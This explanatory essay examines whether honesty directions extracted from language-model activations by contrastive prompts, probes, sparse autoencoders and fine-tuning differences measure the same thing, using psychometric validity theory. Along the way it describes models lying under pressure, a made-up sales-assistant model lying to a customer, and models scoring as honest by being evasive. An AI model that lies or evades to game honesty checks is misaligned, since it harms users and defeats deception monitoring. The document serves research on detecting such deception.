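# Do different methods of finding honesty directions in language models measure the same thing?

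## What honesty directions and construct validity are

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute the next word. Researchers can read these lists while the model runs and treat each one as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An honesty direction is a direction in this space that separates honest responses from dishonest ones. Measuring how far along it a response falls might reveal a lie that nobody could spot from the wording, and shifting the model's numbers along it might make the model more honest.

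Researchers find an honesty direction by comparing the model's activations under prompts that ask for opposite behaviour, training a classifier on labelled examples, searching the features learned by a second network (a sparse autoencoder), or comparing the model before and after further training.

Suppose two teams look for an honesty direction in the same model. The first follows *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). It tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then a dishonest one, puts the same sentence about blue whales after both instructions, and fits a classifier to the difference. The second follows *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*. It takes 50 scenarios, gives the model an aligned set of standing instructions and then a malicious one, and fits a classifier that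 separates the two sets of answers. Each team ends up with a few thousand numbers and calls them the honesty direction. Each may get good results on its own test data, but the first team's direction might reflect an instruction to pretend, and the second's might reflect malice. Those results alone therefore wouldn't show that both teams had measured honesty.

### From activations to a score

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.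 For example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one after "New Orleans is in". The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations of a set of honest responses average (4, 5) and those of a set of dishonest responses average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which points from the dishonest average to the honest one. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To project an activation onto this direction, we multiply the matching coordinates and add the products. A new response with an average activation of (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. To interpret this score, we compare it with the scores of the two averages, which are 6.4 for honest and 1.4 for dishonest. Their midpoint is 3.9, so the new response is slightly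 on the dishonest side.

Suppose the second team, using other data, finds the direction (1, 0). The same response scores 2 on this direction. Another response, at (3, 1), scores 2.6 on the first team's direction and 3 on the second's. The teams therefore disagree about which response is more honest, although their directions are only 53 degrees apart.

Martorell and Bianchi's *Don't Ask* (2026) used this kind of score to track four moods or attitudes in eight models: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They also tested their directions by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. A separate judge model compared the two versions of each response and picked the one steered towards the intended pole 63 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model and the concept. Unlike a score alone, steering shows that a direction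 can influence behaviour, but it doesn't show what else the steering changes.

Researchers usually summarize how well a score separates two groups with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen honest response scores higher than a randomly chosen dishonest one. For example, three honest and three dishonest responses make nine pairs, and if the honest response scores higher in eight of them, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC of 0 means the dishonest response scores higher in every pair, so the direction separates the groups perfectly but has the wrong sign. The calculation assumes the labels are correct, and many of the problems in measuring honesty start with the labels.

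### What honesty can mean

The easiest label to obtain is truth, meaning whether a statement matches the facts. It is also the furthest from the everyday sense of honesty, because a person can be sincerely wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's statement with its belief and, separately, its belief with the facts. Belief here means the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

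Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B and is made with the intent that the listener accept S as true. An actor who says something he doesn't believe on stage isn't lying, because he doesn't intend the audience to accept it as true. Silence isn't a lie either, because it makes no statement, and for this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* holds that nobody can lie by omission. People can still deceive by omission, or by choosing true statements that lead a listener to a false conclusion.

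Different labeling methods can give the same answer opposite labels. In a made-up example, a shop uses a model as a sales assistant and instructs it to close sales. A customer asks whether a certain heater was ever recalled. It wasn't, but when asked neutrally in several ways, the model consistently answers that the maker recalled it in 2021, so its default belief is mistaken. The model tells the customer, "No, there has never been a recall." This answer is true but contradicts the model's default belief, and it is a lie if the model gave it to win the customer over. A researcher who labels by fact-checking would label the answer honest, while one who labels by belief would label it dishonest.

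| Answer | True? | Agrees with default belief? | Lie? | Attempt to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, there has never been a recall," to close the sale | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Yes, in 2021" | no | yes | no | no |
| "It passed its last safety inspection" (true, and the model's default belief), to dodge the question | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "No, there has never been a recall," as a line in a play the customer asked for | yes | no | no | no |

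Honesty as a character trait has no column because it is a disposition that shows over many situations, so one answer cannot settle it. Researchers who look for persona directions, which are meant to represent character traits, label whole batches of responses. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), for example, one batch comes from a model instructed to express the trait and the other from the same model instructed to do the opposite. An accurate, sincere sentence in the second batch still counts towards the dishonest average.

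Published "honesty" work uses all of these senses. The label in the first team's recipe records which role the model had been told to play. It cannot be truth, because the blue-whale sentence is true under both instructions. The second team's label records whether the standing instructions were malicious, which covers much more than honesty. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a study of what its subtitle calls synthetic dishonesty, gets its contrast from training a model on wrong answers.

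Ren and colleagues' results show that accuracy is a poor stand-in for honesty in practice. They put models under pressure to state something false, for instance in a press statement, and separately asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect yes-or-no questions. A second model translated the answers into positions on the fact, and a program compared them. Among 27 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). This comparison between models does not directly measure the activations inside any one of them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out deception by omission, builds the intent to mislead into the scenarios without checking for it in each response, and does not count an evasive answer as a lie. A model can therefore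 improve its honesty score by being evasive.

### Whether there are beliefs to read

Default belief and lying both require a model to have something like beliefs. Some critics argue that a language model cannot know or believe anything because it only predicts which words follow which.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, think this argument mistakenly infers how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth some of the time because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track what is true because that helps it predict text. They consider it largely an empirical question whether a given model does so.

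They were pessimistic about the two detectors they tested. The first was a set of classifiers trained on labelled true and false sentences. The classifiers were more than 80 percent accurate on sentences without negations. Their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent on a dataset of common facts that included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negations. The second detector used no truth labels and looked for any pattern that behaves like a probability, so that the values for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. This test alone cannot identify truth, because many other properties also pass it. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both also add up to 1.

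Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed criteria to address these failures. A representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, stays coherent when someone rephrases or negates a sentence, works the same way across subjects, and helps produce the output. The last condition matters a great deal for honesty directions because a classifier can decode information that the model never uses.

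The behaviour of strong models, at least, gives some support for describing them as having beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examined models' choices in simple decision problems and found only a weak form of belief, tied to the particular decision.

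There is decent evidence that "what the model believes" usefully summarizes what a capable model will answer and decide. That is enough to define a default belief by questioning the model, but it is not evidence that any direction in the activations encodes the belief. Smolin and Wilder also found that inferred beliefs shift as a model reasons, so the default belief, taken from a fresh conversation, may differ from the conclusion at the end of a long chain of thought. A response can then contradict the default belief but agree with that conclusion.

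### Validating a measure without a gold standard

Honesty detectors have no equivalent of the standard weights used to check bathroom scales. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they would need to evaluate a detector.

Psychologists had the same difficulty with tests of anxiety and intelligence. The standard answer comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which calls what a test is meant to measure a construct, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." Construct validity is the degree to which a test reflects its construct, and it matters whenever no single outcome is good enough to define that construct.

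Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to describe how well X predicts sweating, but it doesn't show that X measures anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with how tense fellow students rate the person and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, as a theory of anxiety predicts. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. No single correlation validates the test, and the case for it rests on the whole pattern of expected correlations and expected lack of correlations, which they call a nomological network.

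With a network like this, a measure can become more reliable than the observations it started from. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Later they came to trust thermometers over touch, because the readings were more regular and fitted better with physical theory. An honesty direction might likewise start from rough human labels and become more reliable than they are, but only if it connects to enough other facts.

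Two of their warnings apply to the two teams. The first is that people who mean different things by a word cannot rely on the same validation of a test. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second researcher that the test works will convince the first that it fails. The same problem arises when one team uses "honesty" to talk about lying and the other uses it to talk about good character. The second warning is that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the construct itself, and the result does not show which. Low agreement between honesty directions might mean that one method is bad, or that "honesty" is several things.

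Validity also comes in degrees, and we can sometimes put an upper limit on it. Suppose that creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. Similarly, if honesty and cheerfulness are independent and an honesty score correlates 0.80 with the cheerfulness of responses, at least 64 percent of the score's reliable variation is irrelevant to honesty.

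Later theorists proposed rivals to this account. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Others, following Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, ask whether the evidence supports a particular use of the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because it defines an attribute without requiring proof that the model has it. He is writing about benchmarks, which measure only outputs. Researchers who work with activations can intervene on them, so they are better able to test Borsboom's causal condition, though Freiesleben considers the existing evidence from such work too fragmentary for complex attributes.

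*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers who measure social concepts take a convenient geometric quantity, usually a similarity between vectors that represent texts, and call it "novelty" or "bias" without checking that it measures that concept. It argues formally that learning from unlabelled text alone does not fix the axes of the resulting space. Under standard assumptions, one can rotate the space so that its axes mix the concept with topic, style or length, and the rotated space fits the text equally well. This proof does not directly apply to honesty directions, because the labels and contrasting prompts used to find them add information that unlabelled text lacks. But researchers who look for honesty directions also tend to name a vector after the data that produced it.

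### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a study design for testing construct validity. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it, such as the format of the questions, the habits of the raters, or, for a direction, the wording of the prompts. Researchers can't separate these two influences with only one trait and one method, so they measure several traits, each by several methods, and examine all the correlations together. Different measures of honesty will agree with each other if the scores mainly reflect the trait. If the scores mainly reflect the method, measures that share a method will agree even when they are supposed to measure different traits.

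In this scheme, reliability is agreement between two very similar attempts to measure the same thing, such as the same recipe run on two halves of the data. Convergent validity is agreement between very different attempts, such as a classifier and a sparse autoencoder feature. Discriminant validity is separation from measures of something else, so an honesty score should correlate more closely with another honesty score than with politeness. Criterion validity, which Cronbach and Meehl discuss at more length, is success in predicting an independently observed outcome, such as whether a model will contradict its default belief under pressure.

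One of Campbell and Fiske's examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Classmates rated each child on several traits, including honesty, and the children took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The two measures of honesty correlated 0.12, and the test's honesty score correlated slightly better with classmates' ratings of poise (0.16). The test's low reliability (0.38) limited how well it could correlate with anything, but by the usual formula the two honesty measures could still have correlated at about 0.55. Classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated 0.74, nearly as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings (0.80). The classmates had probably formed a general impression of each child and rated every trait by it.

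Campbell and Fiske complained that full matrices were rare and that most studies measured only one trait by two methods or several traits by one method. Research on directions in language models is in much the same state in late 2026. No published study appears to have used all four methods to extract directions for honesty and several other traits in the same model.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) covers 388 traits. Directions for the same trait, drawn from different pairs of characters, had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions for different traits. But all the directions came from prompting, so this is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several lie detectors, rather than many traits, on the same models, but all the detectors are probes (simple classifiers trained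 on activations). *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, in two ways. Both methods start from the same 50 pairs of prompts per trait and differ only in the algorithm, so they are rather similar.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) combines two of the four methods by passing probes for five traits, such as autonomy and deference, through a sparse autoencoder. The resulting directions were almost perpendicular, but steering along them changed overlapping behaviours, so distinct directions are weak evidence of distinct traits.

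Other researchers have applied the 1959 logic more fully, but to what models write. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) measured each of five personality traits with two questionnaires, and *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compared three versions of a questionnaire that share no sentences. Martorell and Bianchi come closest to a matrix that includes activations. They measured their four states both with a probe and by asking the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. Just after the question, the ratings rose with the matching probe on average for all four states. But a rating followed its own probe more closely than it followed any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Researchers studying only one state would have found the positive link but could not have made this comparison.

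## How the four methods produce a direction

A researcher has to extract a direction for each combination of trait and method before filling a matrix of them. Each of the four methods produces one vector with as many coordinates as an activation. But the methods start from different data, and each requires the researcher to make choices that can change the vector substantially.

### Contrastive prompts

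*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method. As in the blue-whale example, each true statement appears after an instruction to pretend to be honest and, separately, after one to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers cut each statement off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and record the activation of the last remaining token each time. They then pair the honest and dishonest activations from the same point in the same statement and subtract one from the other. This removes most of what the two activations share, such as the topic, and leaves the effect of the instruction.

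This effect varies from pair to pair, and the researchers need a single vector. They scale the differences to the same length and compute the first principal component, which is the direction along which a set of points varies the most. Before computing it, they reverse the sign of every second difference, because the calculation normally begins by subtracting the average of all the points, which would remove the effect that the differences share. Suppose four differences are (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). In all four, the instruction adds 3 to the first coordinate. But the average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves points that vary only in the second coordinate, so the first principal component would be (0, 1). Reversing every second difference gives (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). These points vary mostly in the first coordinate, so the component is (1, 0), which matches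 the effect common to all four differences.

Either end of a principal component could represent honesty, so Zou and colleagues use labels to choose one. They otherwise describe the procedure as unsupervised because the algorithm receives no labels, although the two instructions effectively label the examples here. They report that 5 to 128 examples are usually enough, and their honesty vector distinguished the two instructions in over 90 percent of new examples. A lie detector built from this vector also reacted when the model only wrote about the consequences of lying.

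The same study extracts a separate direction for truthfulness. For this direction, the prompt contains a question and an answer and stops just before the model would state how truthful the answer is, and the researchers take the activation at that point. The honesty method also uses prompts and a principal component, but it records the model playing a role rather than about to judge an answer, so the two directions are not guaranteed to match.

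For persona directions, the model usually writes the text itself. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* follows a recipe that Chen and colleagues formalized in 2025. It starts from a short description of a trait, from which a language model can write pairs of opposite instructions and questions likely to bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each response, then over all the responses in each set, and subtracts:

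v = (average for responses that show the trait) − (average for responses that don't)

Models don't always follow these instructions. If a model answers honestly despite an instruction to deceive, its answer is averaged with the deceptive ones, which reduces the difference between the two averages. To reduce this problem, a second model, the judge, can score how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The researcher then drops responses that don't fit their instruction, for example by keeping only scores above 50 in one set and below 50 in the other. If the judge scores vague answers as dishonest, the vector will partly represent vagueness.

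Filtering doesn't help if the model never shows the trait. When the instruction contained the word "evil", OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples, so the researchers had nothing to average and had to use a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. When a model writes its own responses, the dishonest ones may also be longer or more elaborate than the honest ones, and the difference of averages includes that too. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the same words in both versions, but the model then processes a sentence that someone else chose and never composes a lie.

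The choice of opposite also helps define the direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each direction as representing a pair of opposites rather than a single concept. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 pairs, always starting the two opposing stories from the same setup. One pair contrasts intellectual honesty about one's limits with overclaiming. The resulting direction may differ from one that contrasts honesty with deliberate deception, even if both are called "honesty".

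They also tested how many stories a direction needs. With 8 stories per side, the difference of averages separated new stories fairly well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model and the test. But two directions from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from two halves of the full set had a similarity above 0.99. A small dataset can produce a useful detector even though its exact direction depends heavily on which stories are in the sample.

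The wording of the instructions matters even when the statements stay the same. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 classifiers on activations from the pretend-to-be-honest setup. They left out the last few tokens of each statement so the classifiers could not learn whether it turned out to be true. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts in the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in how well the classifiers detected deception in Gemma 2 9B, and 71.0 percent in the larger Llama 3.3 70B. No other single choice explained more than 6 percent.

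Scherbakov and colleagues, however, found that placing their stories in five different prompt formats hardly changed the directions. The two results are compatible because the contrasting stories differ in their text but share the same format, while the two sides of the classifiers' training data differ only in the instruction. The instruction therefore determines what the classifiers learn.

### Probes

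A probe is trained on labeled activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. They took the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Earlier in the study, they had found that swapping the activations around this point between true and false statements changed the model's verdict.

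Several algorithms can turn such data into a direction. Logistic regression gives each activation x a probability of being honest, or true:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w·x is the projection of x onto w, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the resulting w is the direction.

The difference of means is simpler. As in the earlier example with averages of (4, 5) and (1, 1), it is the honest average, μ₊, minus the dishonest one, μ₋:

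v = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference and corrects it:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies within the two groups and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of noisy coordinates and corrects for correlations between coordinates.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) sorts probes by what they are designed to do. The difference of means assumes that true and false statements lie on opposite sides along some direction. Logistic regression and small neural networks don't make this assumption and are trained only to predict the labels. A neural network may predict them well, but it doesn't yield a single direction.

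### Why two probes on the same data disagree

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates. Honesty raises only the first, by 3, so it moves activations along (1, 0). Greater response length raises both equally, so it moves them along (1, 1). Honest and dishonest responses are equally long on average.

Length cancels out of the averages, so the difference of means is (3, 0), which is exactly the direction of honesty. But it is a mediocre detector, because a long dishonest response can outscore a short honest one. A better detector would use the second coordinate, which depends on length but not on honesty, to subtract length from the first. Suppose length contributes a variance of 4 to each coordinate and random noise adds another 1. Each coordinate then has a variance of 5 within each group, and their covariance is 4. Linear discriminant analysis turns (3, 0) into a multiple of (5, −4),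 which is 39 degrees away. If length and noise follow normal distributions, the AUROC rises from 0.83 with the difference of means to 0.94 with linear discriminant analysis.

Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis if there are unlimited data and both groups have the same covariance. Logistic regression would therefore also approach (5, −4) in this example. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated, all three algorithms would give (1, 0).

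Real datasets are limited, so researchers usually add a penalty that keeps w small. With a very strong penalty and groups of equal size, logistic regression gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means. The strength of the penalty can therefore change the direction considerably.

The two vectors also steer the model differently. Adding (1, 0) increases honesty without changing length. Adding (5, −4) is the same as adding (9, 0), which lies along the honesty direction, and subtracting (4, 4), which lies along the length direction, so the model might become more honest but also give shorter responses. When properties overlap in the activations, no single vector is best for both reading and steering, because a good reading direction has to cancel out whatever else affects the score, while a good steering direction should contain the property and as little else as possible.

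Marks and Tegmark found such a gap in LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model. They gave the model claims about what Spanish words mean, asked it to label each one true or false, and shifted its activations along each probe's direction. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false claims as true with as much confidence as it did true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although both classified the claims about equally well. The scores were closer in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, at 0.81 and 0.61.

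Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern for utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate readings but hardly changed the model's output, while the difference of means had the best overall results across their tests.

However, a strong steering effect doesn't establish what a vector represents. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means between likely and unlikely text unrelated to facts. The resulting vector classified truth poorly but scored 0.70 in the same steering test on the 13B model. They suggest that true claims in that test were also more probable, so steering towards probable text could look like steering towards truth.

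High accuracy on familiar data is even weaker evidence that a probe has found honesty. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. A probe trained on the standard pretend-to-be-honest prompts averaged only 0.689 on the ten datasets. With thousands of coordinates available, a probe can nearly always separate two groups, but the difference it uses may not be honesty.

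### Probes without labels

Labels are hard to get when nobody knows the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, the label-free detector that Levinstein and Herrmann later tested. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's activation for each.

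The most obvious difference between the copies is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the answer is true. For each question, the training minimizes

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, so without the second term the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25.

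Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the total unchanged, so the method doesn't determine the sign of the direction. Burns and colleagues evaluated both signs and kept the more accurate one. Across five models and ten datasets, the probe's accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels.

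Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved Levinstein and Herrmann's point that other properties can pass this test, and showed that any yes-or-no property of a question can. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 if the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the probe's total score is 0, the best possible. The proof shows that such probes exist in principle, but training may not find them.

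Training did find them in their experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A plain principal component of the differences gave similar results, so the method seems to find whichever property stands out most in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

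### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't start from honesty at all. Researchers train it on activations from large amounts of ordinary text, and only afterwards look for a feature that seems to fit. In its basic form it has two steps:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E turns an activation x into a long list f of feature values, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder matrix D turns f into x̂, an approximation of x. The vectors b and c are constants. Training keeps x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero, so that a few features account for each activation. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates.

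Each feature has an encoder direction, its row in E, which determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder direction, its column in D, which it adds to the reconstruction. The two differ for the same reason that logistic regression and the difference of means do. In the example with honesty and length, two features could rebuild every activation apart from the noise, with decoder directions (1, 0) for honesty and (1, 1) for length. To read how much honesty an activation contains, the encoder has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, so the encoder direction for honesty is (1, −1), 45 degrees from its decoder direction. Real autoencoders have far more features than coordinates, so they can't separate all of them perfectly, but their decoder directions overlap in the same way.

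A logistic regression probe is built for reading, while a decoder direction is suited to steering, so some disagreement between them would arise even if both methods had found the same property. It makes more sense to compare the probe with the encoder direction and the difference of means with the decoder direction.

A researcher can choose a "deception" feature by picking one whose automatic label mentions deception. A language model writes each label, a short description of the feature, based on the passages in which the feature is most active. But a feature that responds to stories about liars could get that label without being active when the model itself lies.

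Choosing by contrast avoids relying on a description. Zhao and colleagues run examples with and without a concept through the autoencoder, average each feature's value in the two groups, and rank the features by the absolute difference. They keep the top k, set the rest to zero and rebuild the activations. They then train a probe on the rebuilt activations or compute a difference of means. Apart from a term for reconstruction error, that difference is a weighted sum of decoder directions:

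v = (change in feature 1) × d₁ + (change in feature 2) × d₂ + …

where d₁ is the decoder direction of the first feature kept, and so on. With k between 1,000 and 10,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, the result is less a single "sycophancy feature" than a filtered version of the ordinary difference of means.

Filtering improved steering somewhat for sycophancy but slightly reduced its effect for refusal. For sycophancy, the plain difference of means raised the share of responses in the desired direction by 16 percentage points, and the best filtered version raised it by 26. The evidence for an improvement is modest because each test used 50 prompts, so one response is worth 2 points, and the researchers report the best of several values of k.

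A third option is to train a probe on the feature values instead of the original activations. The probe learns one weight per feature, and multiplying D by the list of weights gives a vector in activation space. The study of a 35-billion-parameter model used this kind of combination to steer for autonomy and deference. With this method, the labelled examples determine the direction almost as much as with an ordinary probe.

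Sparse autoencoders can fail before a researcher chooses a feature, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity rather than concepts people care about. One concept may be spread over several features, so a researcher who picks only one gets part of the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which these features did worse than simpler methods, which is why they returned to the difference of means.

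### Fine-tuning differences

Further training on a set of examples, known as fine-tuning, can make a model more or less honest. Comparing its activations before and after gives another direction. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 pieces of ordinary text to both versions of a model and took the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer. For each of the five positions, they computed

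v = average over texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Both versions process the same words, so the effects of the text largely cancel out. The labels, in effect, come from the examples someone chose for fine-tuning.

The method's main weakness is that these examples usually have a topic. Minder and colleagues studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, and the differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When the researchers added its difference vector to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks. Similarly, if a model learned to lie from conversations about used cars, the vector might represent cars more than lying.

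Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this effect, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. A researcher could also fine-tune a second copy on honest answers to the same questions and compare the two fine-tuned models. The effect of the topic should then largely cancel out, and the labels would be explicit.

Instead of averaging whole activations, a researcher can look for the features that changed. One way is to run a sparse autoencoder on both versions and rank its features by how much their average values differ. Another is a crosscoder, a variant that learns one shared list of features for both models but gives each feature a separate decoder direction in each model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe the usual ranking, which compares the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

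R = (length in the original model) / (length in the original model + length in the fine-tuned model)

The feature belongs to the original model if R is close to 1 and to the fine-tuned model if R is close to 0. An R of 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally.

Kassem and colleagues argue that ordinary crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because rare changes contribute little to reconstruction. They add a training term that rewards predicting the difference between the models, and reserve most of the features for it. Adding or subtracting the decoder vectors of the top-ranked features changed behaviour in the expected way in the ten fine-tuned models they studied. But some features mixed several concepts. One that the researchers labelled a "toxic persona" was most active on sexualized language, role-play, manipulative persuasion and cryptocurrency. We would learn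 little about any one of these by steering with it, and a feature produced by fine-tuning for dishonesty might be just as mixed.

### From weight changes to activation shifts

Fine-tuning changes activations indirectly, by changing the model's weights, the numbers by which the model multiplies its activations. The change in the weights, ΔW, is a grid of numbers, not a vector in activation space, so we can't directly measure the angle between it and an honesty direction.

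In the simplest case, a layer turns an input x into Wx. After fine-tuning it produces (W + ΔW)x, so the output shifts by ΔWx, which depends on the input. Suppose ΔW adds the input's second coordinate to the output's first. For an input of (1, 2), the output shifts by (2, 0), but for (1, −1) it shifts by (−1, 0), in the opposite direction. Averaging the shift over many inputs gives one vector, which depends on the inputs as well as on the weights.

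Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, apply this idea to whole networks. They multiply the weight change by a strength s, where 0 gives the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one. For each input, they calculate how fast the activation h at a given layer starts to change as s rises from 0, and they average the results:

v = average over inputs of ∂h/∂s at s = 0

They also derive upper limits on two kinds of error. The first arises because activations may not change in a straight line as s rises, and its limit grows with the curvature and with the square of s. The second arises because the same average shift is applied to every input, though each would need a different one. Kunda and colleagues trained their weight changes to keep the curvature low, and the resulting vectors steered more accurately than those from existing methods.

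This vector can differ from the one that Minder and colleagues compute, because theirs compares the original model with the finished one. For example, if an activation shifts by (2s, 2s²), its rate of change at s = 0 is (2, 0), but its full change at s = 1 is (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away. The two methods are guaranteed to give the same direction only if the activation moves in a straight line.

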